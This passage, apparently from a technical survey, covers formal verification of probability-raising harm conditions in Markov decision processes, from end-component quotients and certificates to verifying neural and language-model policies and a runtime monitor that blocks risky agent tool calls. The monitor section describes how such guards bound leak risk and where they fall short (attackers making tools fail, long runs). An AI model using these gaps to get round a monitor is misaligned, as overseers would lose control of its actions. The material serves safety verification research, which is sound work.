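Two copies can also be used to compare taking an action in a state s with never taking it there. The PHL paper expresses this as a formula that compares different schedulers. Baier and colleagues use a candidate state instead, so both probabilities belong to the same scheduler.

They make two copies of the model. In the first, the action under test is the only one available in s, and in the second, every other action in s is available but that one isn't. A new start state leads to s in either copy with probability 1/2. Let a be the probability of harm in the first copy and b the probability in the second. The overall probability of harm is (a + b)/2, so reaching s in the first copy raises the probability of harm exactly when

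a > (a + b)/2

which is the same as a > b. In their example, harm has probability 1/4 after the action and 1/8 overall. It follows that b = 0, so harm occurs only if the agent takes the action.

The same construction works for whole policies, with p and d in place of the two copies of s. In the road example, the highest probability of harm after p is m = 0.3. The lowest overall probability, once p has its forced action, is h = 1/2 · 0.3 + 1/2 · 0.2 = 0.25. Since h is less than m, the single-state test from the previous section reports a violation, just as the relational algorithm does. The coin toss doesn't prevent this false alarm, because the environment chooses the road after the toss and can react to the result. If it had to choose before the toss, both policies would face the same road.

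Baier and colleagues also suggest using automata to compare larger groups of schedulers, such as those that follow a certain rule and those that don't.

For single actions, the construction requires that no run can return to s. Suppose a delivery robot returns to its dock every evening, and we want to know whether leaving without a full charge makes an accident more likely. The first copy would force the robot to leave without a full charge every time, but we also want to know the effect of doing so only once. Numbering the visits would make each one a separate state and remove the cycle, but a finite model can't number every visit of a robot that works indefinitely.

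## Why must end components be removed first, and what does removal preserve?

A robot that works indefinitely can stay in an end component forever, which makes some of the expected frequencies in the equations infinite. The standard remedy is to merge each end component into a single state before writing the equations. Without this step, the equations can give wrong answers, some of which would let a dangerous system pass.

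### How the equations fail

The smallest example has a start state s with two actions. "Wait" leads back to s, and "go" leads to harm. A scheduler that always waits never causes harm, so the lowest probability of harm is 0. The frequency equation for s is

x_wait + x_go = 1 + x_wait

The x_wait terms cancel, which leaves x_go = 1. Every solution therefore sends one unit of flow through the exit, and a linear programme that minimises the probability of harm returns 1.

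These solutions match real schedulers, but only ones that eventually leave s. For example, x_wait = 9 gives a scheduler that waits with probability 9/10 at each step and so eventually goes. "Always wait" would need x_go = 0 and an infinite x_wait, so no solution represents it. Because x_wait has no upper limit, a programme that maximises the time spent waiting has no maximum.

Overstating the lowest probability of harm can make a safety test pass when it should fail. Suppose "go" leads to a state c with probability 1/2 and straight to harm otherwise, and harm follows c with probability 1/2. The single-state test passes c if h, the lowest probability of harm from the start, is at least m, the highest probability of harm from c. Here m = 1/2 and h = 0, because a scheduler can wait forever at the start. But the equations still force x_go = 1, so they give h = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and c passes. It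 should fail, because a scheduler can toss a fair coin at the start, go if it lands heads and wait forever if it lands tails. Harm then has probability 3/8 overall and 1/2 after c, so c raises the probability of harm.

A loop without an exit is worse. Suppose the only action at the start leads to harm with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state d, where a robot patrols forever. The equation for d is

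x_d = 1/2 + x_d

which has no solution. A search for a scheduler with a harm probability of at least 0.4 therefore finds nothing. Normally this would prove that no such scheduler exists, but here harm has probability 1/2 whatever the scheduler does. A tool can catch this error by first checking that the frequency equations have a solution on their own. That check wouldn't help in the earlier examples, where they do.

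Loops can also carry flow that no run produces. If nothing leads to d except d itself, its equation becomes x_d = x_d, and any number satisfies it. If d is a charging station and a designer adds a constraint that requires at least ten visits to it, the solver can set x_d to 10 even though no run reaches d. Deleting unreachable states doesn't solve the problem, because flow can also circulate in a loop that some schedulers enter but the scheduler being evaluated avoids.

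### False lower bounds

Certificates for lower bounds can fail for the same reason. In the two-action example, let s have a floor of 1, the same as harm. "Wait" leads back to s and "go" leads to harm, so neither action leads to a lower average floor. The floors therefore pass the test and appear to prove that harm is certain under every scheduler.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) use this test in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*. In their system of inequalities, the row for "wait" reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so it places no limit on the floor of s. They exclude such models by assuming that a run can reach a final state from every other state under every scheduler. In a finite model, this is equivalent to reaching a final state with probability 1 under every scheduler.

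Chatterjee and colleagues give each finished state an action that leads back to the same state. With this convention, the plain test fails in every model that has a safe outcome, because we can assign a floor of 1 to every state, including the safe ones, and every action will pass. The true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations these floors satisfy, but the test only ensures that the floors don't exceed the largest solution.

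Upper bounds remain sound as long as no ceiling is negative, because valid non-negative ceilings can't be lower than the smallest solution. Funke and colleagues don't need to forbid negative ceilings, since without end components no valid ceiling can be negative. In the patrol example, where d is an end component, we could give d a ceiling of −1 and the start a ceiling of 0. The action at the start gives an average ceiling of 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−1) = 0, and d leads only to itself, so both ceilings are valid. They would wrongly imply that harm is impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by requiring every value to lie between 0 and 1, which forces the start's ceiling to be at least 1/2.

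Checking harm against a threshold requires only an upper bound on its probability. Comparing a policy with a default also requires a lower bound for the default, and a false one can invalidate the comparison. Suppose s is the start of the default's copy of the model, where the environment chooses between "wait" and "go". If the default is given a false lower bound of 1, every policy passes, even one that always causes harm.

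Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by adding ranks to their certificates. With ranks, s can have a positive floor only if each of its actions can lead to a state of lower rank. The action "wait" leads only back to s, so the floor of s must be 0.

Ranks also help to prove a lower bound on the highest probability of harm, which a certificate needs to show that a threshold fails. Suppose that at s, "go" leads to harm half the time and to safety otherwise, so the highest probability of harm is 1/2. Each state needs only one action that maintains its floor, and "wait" maintains a floor of 1, so without ranks a certificate could give a false lower bound of 1. Ranks prevent this by requiring that a run can get closer to harm using only actions that maintain the floor. A floor of 1 fails this requirement because "wait" is the only action at s that maintains it. A floor of 1/2 is valid because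 "go" also maintains it and can lead to harm in one step. The certificate doesn't have to list a scheduler separately, because the floors and ranks determine one.

Value iteration with a sound stopping rule has the same problem. Its upper estimate for s starts at 1 and never falls to 1/2, because "wait" always gives 1 again. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore merge the end components before running this method.

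### Building the quotient

Ranks can repair certificates for a single maximum or minimum, but to use the frequency equations, and with them the quadratic constraint, we need a model with no end components. The quotient is such a model. Baier and colleagues trace it to Luca de Alfaro's 1997 work and use a later version that adds an exit for runs that never leave a component.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at its dock and can move back and forth between the dock and a hall. From the dock it can take the stairs, where it injures someone with probability 0.2. From the hall it can go out to the street, where the probability is 0.1. The run ends after either trip. The lowest probability of harm is 0, because the robot can stay inside forever, but the frequency equations imply that

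x_stairs + x_street = 1

and so give a minimum of 0.1. Building the quotient takes four steps.

1. Find the maximal end components, meaning those that aren't part of a larger one. Here there is one, which consists of the dock, the hall and the moves between them.
2. Replace each of them with a single new state, here called "building", and redirect every transition that led to one of its old states.
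3. Delete the actions that belong to the component, and keep the others. The building keeps "stairs" and "street".
4. Give each new state an action "stay", which leads to a new terminal state that represents staying in the component forever.

The equation for the building is

x_stairs + x_street + x_stay = 1

and the probability of harm is 0.2 x_stairs + 0.1 x_street, which can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The quotient also corrects the other examples.

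| Model | True probability of harm | Equations without the quotient | Equations with the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or go | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Half harm, half endless patrol | 1/2 | no solution | 1/2 |
| Dock and hall | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

In the example with c, the lowest probability of harm from the start is now 0, so c correctly fails the single-state test.

An action that can leave a component may also lead back into it. If the stairs sometimes returned the robot to the hall, "stairs" in the quotient would sometimes lead from the building back to itself. This loop isn't an end component, because taking the stairs always has some chance of ending the run.

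A basic algorithm for finding the maximal end components first splits the model into parts in which every state can reach every other. It then removes the places where a random transition could lead out of a part. This may break a part into pieces, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) gives a version that takes on the order of n² steps for a model of size n, with each step handling a whole set of states at once. *INTERLEAVE* (2025) presents a faster algorithm of this kind.

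### What the quotient preserves

Baier and colleagues prove that for every scheduler in either the original model or its quotient, some scheduler in the other model reaches each original terminal state with the same probability. The probability of reaching the quotient's new terminal state equals the probability that the original run stays in an end component forever.

To convert a scheduler for the original model into one for the quotient, we ignore what it does inside a component and record only how it leaves. If it leaves the dock and hall by the stairs with probability 0.3, leaves by the street with probability 0.5, and stays forever with probability 0.2, the quotient scheduler picks "stairs", "street" and "stay" with those probabilities. To convert a quotient scheduler back, we use a scheduler that imitates it until it picks "stay", and from then on uses only actions that keep the run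 inside the component.

The order of the changes to the model matters because a candidate state isn't terminal. If the hall were the candidate state and we built the quotient first, we would merge the hall with the rest of the building and could no longer ask whether visiting it raises the probability of harm. Baier and colleagues therefore give each candidate state its forced action before building the quotient. The hall then leads only to terminal states, so it can't belong to an end component. Because runs that visited a candidate end in separate terminal states, the quotient also preserves the probability of reaching the candidate set.

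The quotient discards what happens inside a component, including how long the run stays there, which states it visits and in what order. It doesn't distinguish a robot that crosses the hall once before going out from one that crosses it a thousand times. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the robot recharges before leaving, how much energy it uses, or whether an accident happens within an hour. We can answer the last question without a quotient by adding the remaining time to each state, which ensures that every run ends.

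A harm that doesn't end the run can disappear too. If the robot could scratch a wall in the hall and carry on, the quotient would not show the scratch, because it happens inside the building. If we only need to know whether the harm ever happens, we can avoid this by making the run end the first time it occurs.

Gerlach and colleagues recover some of the lost information for questions about what happens infinitely often. They replace the single "stay" exit with several, one for each combination of target sets that a run can keep visiting while it stays in the component. In one of their examples, three processes in a ring pass tokens to random neighbours, and tokens that meet merge. They ask whether processes 2 and 3 are equally likely to hold a token infinitely often.

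In the correct protocol, a run ends up in a component where a single token keeps circulating. A run that stays there always keeps returning to both processes, so there is one exit, labelled with both. If process 3 is faulty and never passes its token on, the only exit is labelled with process 3. The two probabilities are then 0 and 1, and the property fails. The ordinary quotient would not show this difference, because in both versions the run reaches a component with a single token and stays there. However, labelling exits this way can double their number with each additional target set.

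### Carrying a witness back

An engineer can't directly use a witness scheduler for the quotient to reproduce the problem in the original model. The witness might leave the building by the street with probability 1/4 and by the stairs with probability 3/4, but these exits are in different places, so a scheduler for the original model also has to move between them. Baier and colleagues show how to construct such a scheduler.

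The scheduler handles the exits one at a time. It first goes to the hall and takes the street with probability 1/4. Otherwise it goes back to the dock and takes the stairs. With more exits, the probability of taking each one on reaching it is its probability under the quotient scheduler, divided by the probability that the run hasn't left by an earlier exit. The scheduler can always reach the next exit because every state in an end component can reach every other without leaving the component.

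This scheduler has to remember which exit comes next, but we can remove the memory by dividing expected frequencies as before. On average, a run takes "move" from the dock once and "stairs" 3/4 times, so the memoryless scheduler takes the stairs with probability (3/4) / (7/4) = 3/7 on each visit to the dock. In the hall it takes the street with probability 1/4 and otherwise goes back. If P is the probability of eventually leaving by the stairs, then

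P = 3/7 + 4/7 · 3/4 · P

which gives P = 3/4, as required. Dividing is safe here, even though the original model has an end component, because this scheduler leaves it after finitely many steps on average.

#### Staying with some probability

The memoryless construction requires the quotient scheduler either to choose "stay" in a component with certainty or never to choose it there. If it stays with certainty, the original scheduler follows a fixed rule that never leaves the component. Schedulers restricted in this way are enough to refute the claim that a candidate set always raises the probability of harm, because if any witness against the claim exists, one has this form.

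The safety claim, that the set never raises the probability of harm, is different. In the example with c, let q be the probability of picking "go" in the quotient. The covariance between reaching c and harm is

q/4 − (q/2) · (3q/4) = q/4 − 3q²/8

which is positive only when q is strictly between 0 and 2/3. At q = 0 the run never reaches c, and at q = 1 harm has probability 3/4 overall and only 1/2 after c. Every witness therefore has to stay with some probability and leave with some probability.

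No memoryless scheduler in the original model can do this at s. If it picks "go" with positive probability on each visit, it eventually leaves with probability 1, and if it never picks "go", it never leaves. The fair coin from earlier works because the scheduler stores the result.

We can adapt Baier and colleagues' construction to this case, which they don't consider, by treating "stay" as one more exit. When the scheduler takes that exit, it switches to a rule that never leaves the component. A witness against "never raises" therefore needs at most three memory modes: one before the run reaches the candidate set, one after, and one for staying in a component forever. A tool that searched the original model using only the "before" and "after" modes would wrongly pass c.

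The comparison with a default is easier, because memoryless deterministic schedulers achieve both the policy's maximum and the default's minimum in their separate copies of the model. Gerlach and colleagues show that such a scheduler can be converted back to one for the original model without adding memory or randomisation. When the run enters an end component, the converted scheduler either steers it to one chosen exit or keeps it inside forever.

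#### The cost of removal

The quotient doesn't make the linear programme larger. Each merged component loses at least one internal action and gains one "stay" action, so the number of variables can't increase. The number of equations can't increase either, since one new state replaces one or more old ones and the new terminal state needs no equation.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that finding the maximal end components, building the quotient and mapping a witness back to the original model all take polynomial time. Polynomial-time preprocessing is therefore enough to satisfy the assumption that there are no end components, provided that the model is finite, its transition probabilities are known and every harm ends the run. An agent with unbounded tasks in a partly unknown environment may not meet these conditions.

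## How does a trained policy become part of the model?

The methods described so far start from a finished table of states and transition probabilities. A trained policy is usually a neural network, which takes a list of numbers describing the current situation and returns a score for each action. Verifying the policy first requires combining the network with a model of its environment.

### Building the induced model

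Blood platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank wastes them if it orders too many and may run out if it orders too few. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to place a regional blood bank's daily orders, then verified it with the tool of the same name. Building the trained network into the model takes four steps.

1. Start in the initial state, before the day's order. Ask the network how much to order, and add the one state that this order leads to.
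2. In that state the day's demand is random. Add a next state for each possible demand, from 0 to 20 units, with its probability.
3. Repeat from every new state, skipping any that are already in the model or make no difference to the property. For example, there is no need to continue after the stock has run out.
4. When no new states appear, pass the result to the model checker Storm.

COOL-MC uses only the network's choices, so the network's size and internal structure don't matter. Following only the trained policy can also greatly reduce the number of states. In principle, the weekday, the pending order, the stock of each age and the stage of the day can combine in about 12 billion ways. Of these combinations, 1,684,220 can be reached under some policy, but the trained policy reaches only 5,209.

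If a network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* explains. The verification result then applies to the network together with this rule, so the deployed system needs the same rule.

Storm calculated that the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) with probability 0.029. The lowest probability any policy could achieve is about 3 in 10 billion. Training minimised a combined cost of shortages and waste, which did not force the risk of running out down to its minimum.

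*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the same construction to a treatment benchmark derived from about 17,000 patient records.

### When there is nothing left to search

The blood bank's environment is purely probabilistic, so fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain. Checking the raising condition then takes polynomial time. Storm finds each probability in the condition by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

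Suppose we want to know whether low stock, meaning between one and four units, raises the probability of running out. Gross reports that the stock goes straight from five or more units to nothing, without ever having been low, with probability 0.015. In the earlier notation this is u, the probability of harm without a visit to the candidate set. The probability of harm after a visit is therefore v = 0.029 − 0.015 = 0.014. Low stock raises the probability of harm if

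0.014 / p > 0.029

where p is the probability that the stock is ever low within the 200 steps. So the answer is yes if p is below about 0.48, and one more query to Storm would settle it.

(Gross interprets the 0.015 to mean that about half of all stockouts come without warning. The true share could be higher, because the other half includes runs in which the stock was low, recovered, and later ran out suddenly.)

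If a stockout remains possible from every state, the blood bank will eventually have one with probability 1. No state can raise that probability further, so every candidate set would pass if there were no time limit.

The search over schedulers is needed only if users, adversaries or other agents still have choices. Suppose a hospital may request five extra units on any day, and we can't justify a probability for this. The state in which demand arises then has two actions, "request" and "no request". The network still fixes the orders, but the induced model is an MDP, and the construction has to follow both actions. Storm accepts either kind of model, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that concentrates on MDPs. But Storm's standard queries find a highest or lowest probability, so checking a probability-raising condition while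 choices remain open still needs the methods from the earlier sections.

### Language models as policies

The same construction works if the policy is a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adds two components to COOL-MC. One turns each state into a written prompt, and the other extracts an action from the model's answer. If the answer contains no valid action, a default action can be used instead.

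They tested five small open models on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a walker on a frozen lake (a grid of 16 cells) must reach a frisbee without falling through a hole. The walker moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of each harm, with the number of states and the total time in brackets. The last row is for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

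| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6; 34 s) | 0.98 (17; 15,276 s) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11; 13 s) | 0.97 (17; 13 s) | 0.15 (691; 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11; 7 s) | 0.96 (17; 3 s) | 0 (48; 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11; 21 s) | 0.96 (17; 14 s) | 0 (94; 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11; 5 s) | 0 (4; 0.5 s) | 0 (48; 8 s) |
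| Trained network | 0 (252; 5 s) | 0.18 (14; under 1 s) | 0 (130; under 1 s) |

Mistral's zero probability of falling in is a misleading measure of safety, because its walker never reaches the frisbee. The shortest route passes through seven cells, and Mistral's policy only ever reaches four. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results if the model always answers "up" and the walker slides back and forth along the top edge. An engineer can exclude such policies by also checking that the walker reaches the frisbee without falling in first. DeepSeek's zero in the taxi task should also be read with caution, since the model gave two faulty answers in a chain of only six states.

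Waiting for the language model takes most of the time. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the frozen lake.

*Weight-Space Programming* avoids this problem by asking a language model to write the weights of a small network, which is fast to query. Two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, did this for three tasks. In all 18 runs, the first network achieved the best probability possible for any policy. But the proof then applies only to the small network, not to how the language model would act in its place.

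### What breaks at scale

The number of states grows quickly with the detail of the model. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026), the model of an electric taxi has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid. Fixing the policy helps less when the environment has open choices, because the construction must follow all of them.

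This gets worse when the policy uses memory. The construction requires one action per state, so it assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. Any memory the policy uses must therefore be added to the state. A blood bank policy that used yesterday's demand could need 21 times as many states. A language-model agent usually receives a transcript of everything it has done so far. If each step can have ten results, there are 10^20 possible transcripts after 20 steps.

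Recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, pose a related problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* explains that the analysis should cover only the memory contents that a real history could produce, but this set is very hard to describe. Existing methods tend to include impossible contents, which can cause false alarms. The survey lists recurrent policies, teams of agents and transformers (the type of network behind language models) as open problems.

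Language models also sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, which gives every prompt a single answer, but their results then hold only for that seed. If we know the probability π(a | s) that the policy picks action a in state s, we can put the randomness into the chain:

P(s, t) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t)

where the sum runs over the actions. The software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide these probabilities. Repeated sampling can estimate them, at the price of the errors that come with any estimated probability. Another option is to leave every action that the model might choose open to the scheduler. This is safe but pessimistic, because a scheduler could then choose an action every time that the model picks once in a thousand.

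Continuous inputs such as speed or a camera image rule out the basic construction altogether, because there are infinitely many states to query.

### Checking single decisions

Network verifiers can check infinitely many inputs at once, but only for one decision at a time. A user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that none of those inputs leads to an unacceptable output. The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The inputs are all sensor readings that differ from the true one by at most a given amount of noise, and the unacceptable output is "forward".

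Some verifiers search for a counterexample directly, which is NP-hard. Others take a set of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each action's score. If the highest possible score for "forward" is below the lowest possible score for "left", the robot never drives forward on those inputs. If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the set into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. The second approach scaled better on reinforcement-learning policies in the survey's comparison.

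A single-step guarantee covers what the policy does in a given situation, but not the probability of harm over a whole run. Multi-step guarantees cover whole runs, but they need a model of the environment, or at least safe bounds on its behaviour. The bounds usually get looser with every step. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table are multi-step, and the survey found no standard benchmarks for them.

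We can combine the two kinds of analysis. Suppose a robot's speed ranges from 0 to 2 metres per second, and we divide this range into 20 intervals and treat each one as a state. If a verifier proves that the network always brakes in a given interval, "brake" is the only action there. If the network brakes at some speeds in the interval and coasts at others, we keep both actions and let the scheduler choose. We also have to include every interval the robot could move to next. The scheduler's choices now represent detail that the model leaves out, so we may need to search over schedulers even if there are no users or adversaries.

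Some verifiers map the whole region of inputs where a policy makes unacceptable decisions. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for a collision-avoidance network. RF-ProVe, which relies on sampling, found about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Such a region would be a natural candidate set.

### Merging states

Abstraction shrinks a model by merging states that are similar for the purpose at hand. Schmidt and colleagues decide which states to merge by looking for causes. They define a cause as a minimal set of conditions on the state that guarantees a certain result, such as a high probability of reaching the target. This differs from a probability-raising candidate set. For the taxi, a cause could combine a minimum battery level with a position near the charging station. Their simplest method merges states that satisfy the same causes.

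Merged states may behave differently. Suppose an action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.1 from q and never from r, and we merge q and r. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to handle this:

- Take the average, 0.05. This is simple, but the results can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, the true value is 0.6, and the merged model gives 0.5 or 1 depending on which states they merge.
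- Record the range from 0 to 0.1.
- Let an opponent decide, each time the run arrives, whether it is in q or r.

If the merged model uses a range or an opponent, its best and worst cases always bound the true value. If the agent's policy is already fixed, the opponent is just another scheduler. We can then use these bounds in the single-state test, as long as the candidate state isn't merged with others.

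Merging can also create new end components. Suppose a robot always passes through room 1, then room 2, and then causes harm. If we merge the rooms, the opponent can treat every visit to the merged state as a visit to room 1. The robot then moves to room 2, which is part of the same merged state, so it never leaves that state. The lower bound on the probability of harm falls from 1 to 0, and we have to take a quotient of the merged model before we can use the frequency equations.

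Schmidt and colleagues tested 14 benchmarks. Their simplest method kept less than 20% of the states in 13 of them. A more detailed method gave narrow bounds in 10 and good policies in 5. However, finding the causes requires a full analysis of the original model, which is impossible for the models that most need shrinking. They therefore also took causes from a small version of a model and used them on larger versions. The larger models shrank just as well, but the resulting policies were often worse, and sometimes as bad as possible.

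### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Distillation trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. If each test in the tree compares one input with a fixed threshold, the tree divides the continuous input space into boxes and assigns one action to each, so it needs no network verifier. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that such substitutes are easier to understand but perform less well.

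A proof about the substitute doesn't carry over to the original, even if the two nearly always agree. The policy can visit the few states where they disagree, and it may do so often or at the worst moment. In one run in *Weight-Space Programming*, a language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. The network then agreed with 98.4% of them but no longer met a safety requirement about fuel reserves, and meeting it again took another round of edits guided by the model checker. The safest course is to deploy the substitute itself.

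### Agents that use tools

An agent that reads files, runs commands and sends messages has no fixed list of states to explore. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for language-model agents, includes only one study that treats safety probabilistically, ProbGuard, which uses a Markov chain with statistical error bounds. The survey includes no study that applies this kind of model checking to an agent's plans. Another system, AgentGuard, learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent is running.

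*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call breaks a security rule, and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

In the main example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential data from file a, combines the result with file b and is about to email it to an outsider. File a is confidential with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The tool fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks confidential data if b is confidential, or if a is confidential and the tool fails.

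These three facts may not be independent. If they were, a leak would have probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails (probability 0.1) only when a is confidential and b is not, so a leak has probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the limit is 0.3, assuming independence lets the email through when it should be blocked.

A linear programme finds this worst case. It has one variable for the probability of each combination of true and false facts, so its size doubles with each new fact. For speed, Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller problem that covers only single facts and pairs of facts. Its answer may be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

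If an engineer knows that two facts are positively correlated, they can add the constraint that the covariance isn't negative. Like the raising condition, this constraint contains a product of two unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace the product with a new variable and linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. The same technique could be used on the quadratic constraint for several candidate states. If the relaxed system has no solution, neither does the original, so no witness exists. But a solution of the relaxed system might not be a witness.

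Tests of the method used recorded agent runs, including 197 from Intercode, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A violation here means the exact worst-case probability exceeds the limit. The table shows the Intercode results for limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Method | Share of violations blocked | Share of blocked actions that were violations |
|---|---|---|
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
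| Praline, an earlier solver | 100%, 100%, 100% | 97.9%, 97.9%, 97.1% |
| Simulation, assuming independence | 60.0%, 70.2%, 63.6% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Each fact rounded to true or false | 71.6%, 70.2%, 93.9% | 98.6%, 100%, 96.9% |

The new method took 0.2 seconds on average, and Praline took 1 second. On ATBench, a set of 377 agent runs, the new method took 0.3 seconds and Praline took 7.2. The new method again blocked every violation, with a few unnecessary blocks at the highest limit.

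These results show that the fast bound is close to the exact one, but they don't show that it would stop real leaks at these rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities for the files and the removal tool at random, and they left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. It needs a description of what each tool does to the data, which is hard to supply when agents write their own scripts.

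The bound gets worse as runs get longer. If an agent combines 100 files, each confidential with probability 0.01, then in the worst case every run includes exactly one confidential file. The bound is then 1, compared with 0.63 if the files were independent.

This method looks for the worst case in a single run, after the agent has chosen its actions, by considering every way in which the uncertain facts about that run could be correlated. Blocking one email therefore proves nothing about what the agent will try next. This method also uses a fixed limit instead of a comparison with a default. A scheduler search is done before deployment and looks for the worst case over all possible runs, considering every way in which the open choices could turn out.

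### Has anyone checked a harm comparison on a neural policy?

No published study seems to have checked a probability-raising condition on a neural policy. The closest work is the causal test of Rafieioskouei and colleagues, which they applied to a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot simulator. The test starts from a finished Markov chain and does not specify how to obtain one from a policy. The F-16 controller plans ahead with a model of the aircraft and is not a trained network.

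Gross's blood bank study comes close to comparing a trained policy with a default. He replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which changed the policy in 11.8% of the reachable states, and then rebuilt and rechecked the chain. The probability of a full store, which risks waste, fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103. If the altered policy were the default, the trained policy would narrowly fail a comparison with no tolerance. The reported probability of running out went from 0.029 to 0.0287, but the first figure has too few digits to show which policy is safer. The environment leaves no choices open to a scheduler, so the comparison needs only two calculations.

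## What survives when the transition probabilities are only estimated?

In the blood bank study, the trained policy and its altered version differ by only 0.0002 in their probability of a full store. Storm can calculate both probabilities exactly for a given table of daily demands, but a real blood bank would have to estimate that table from its records. A small error in the estimates could change which policy appears more likely to fill the store.

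A threshold on the probability of harm tolerates more estimation error than a comparison does, because the designer can leave a margin. In a comparison, the system determines the margin, which may be tiny.

### Why comparisons are fragile

In the restricted running example, A′ leads straight to harm with probability 1/4 and otherwise behaves like B. Suppose we know only that B leads to c with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and that harm follows c with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows three models that fit this description.

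| Probability that B leads to c | Harm after c | Highest overall harm | Does c always raise harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4525 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4975 | yes |

The claim that harm has probability at most 0.5 holds in all three models and in every other model within these ranges. The claim about c holds at the midpoint but fails in the second row, where a scheduler that always picks A′ makes harm slightly more likely overall than it is after c.

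Loops can magnify estimation errors. Suppose that at each step a robot causes harm with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues. The probability that it eventually causes harm is 1/2. If the per-step probability of harm is really 0.0011, the eventual probability is 0.0011/0.0021, or about 0.524, so an error of 0.0001 in one transition probability changes the result by about 0.024.

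If the model leaves no choices open, we can skip the table and estimate the probability of harm directly, by simulating many independent runs and counting the harmful ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an estimate from n runs:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be within 0.005 of the true value with 95% confidence, we need

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.005²) ≈ 73,800 runs

A comparison needs two such estimates, or about 147,600 runs in total. If the true probabilities differ by more than 0.01 and each estimate is within 0.005 of its true value, the estimates are in the right order. The probability that both are this accurate is at least 90%, and raising that bound to 95% takes about 87,600 runs per estimate.

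Proving that the order is right takes even more runs, because the two confidence intervals must not overlap. To guarantee this for a true difference just above 0.01, each estimate has to be within 0.0025 of the true value, which takes about 295,000 runs for each policy. For the blood bank's difference of 0.0002, just getting the order right, without proving it, takes about 184 million runs for each policy.

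Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary, especially for rare harms. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval as a sound alternative, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. With Clopper-Pearson, an interval 0.01 wide takes about 38,600 runs in the worst case, when half the runs end in harm, and fewer than 2,000 when about 1% do. The blood bank example would need about 4 million runs for each policy, which is feasible in a simulator but would take far too long in a real blood bank.

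### A range for every probability

Simulation can't cover every scheduler when choices remain open, but we can estimate each transition probability separately and then search the resulting table for the worst-case scheduler. If runs took an action 1,000 times in state s and moved to state t 300 times, we estimate the probability of that transition as 0.3, with a confidence interval around it.

All the intervals have to hold at once, so each gets an equal share of the permitted error. With 1,000 unknown transitions and a permitted error of 1%, each interval must hold with 99.999% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires only about 3.3 times as many samples per transition as 95% confidence does, for intervals of the same width.

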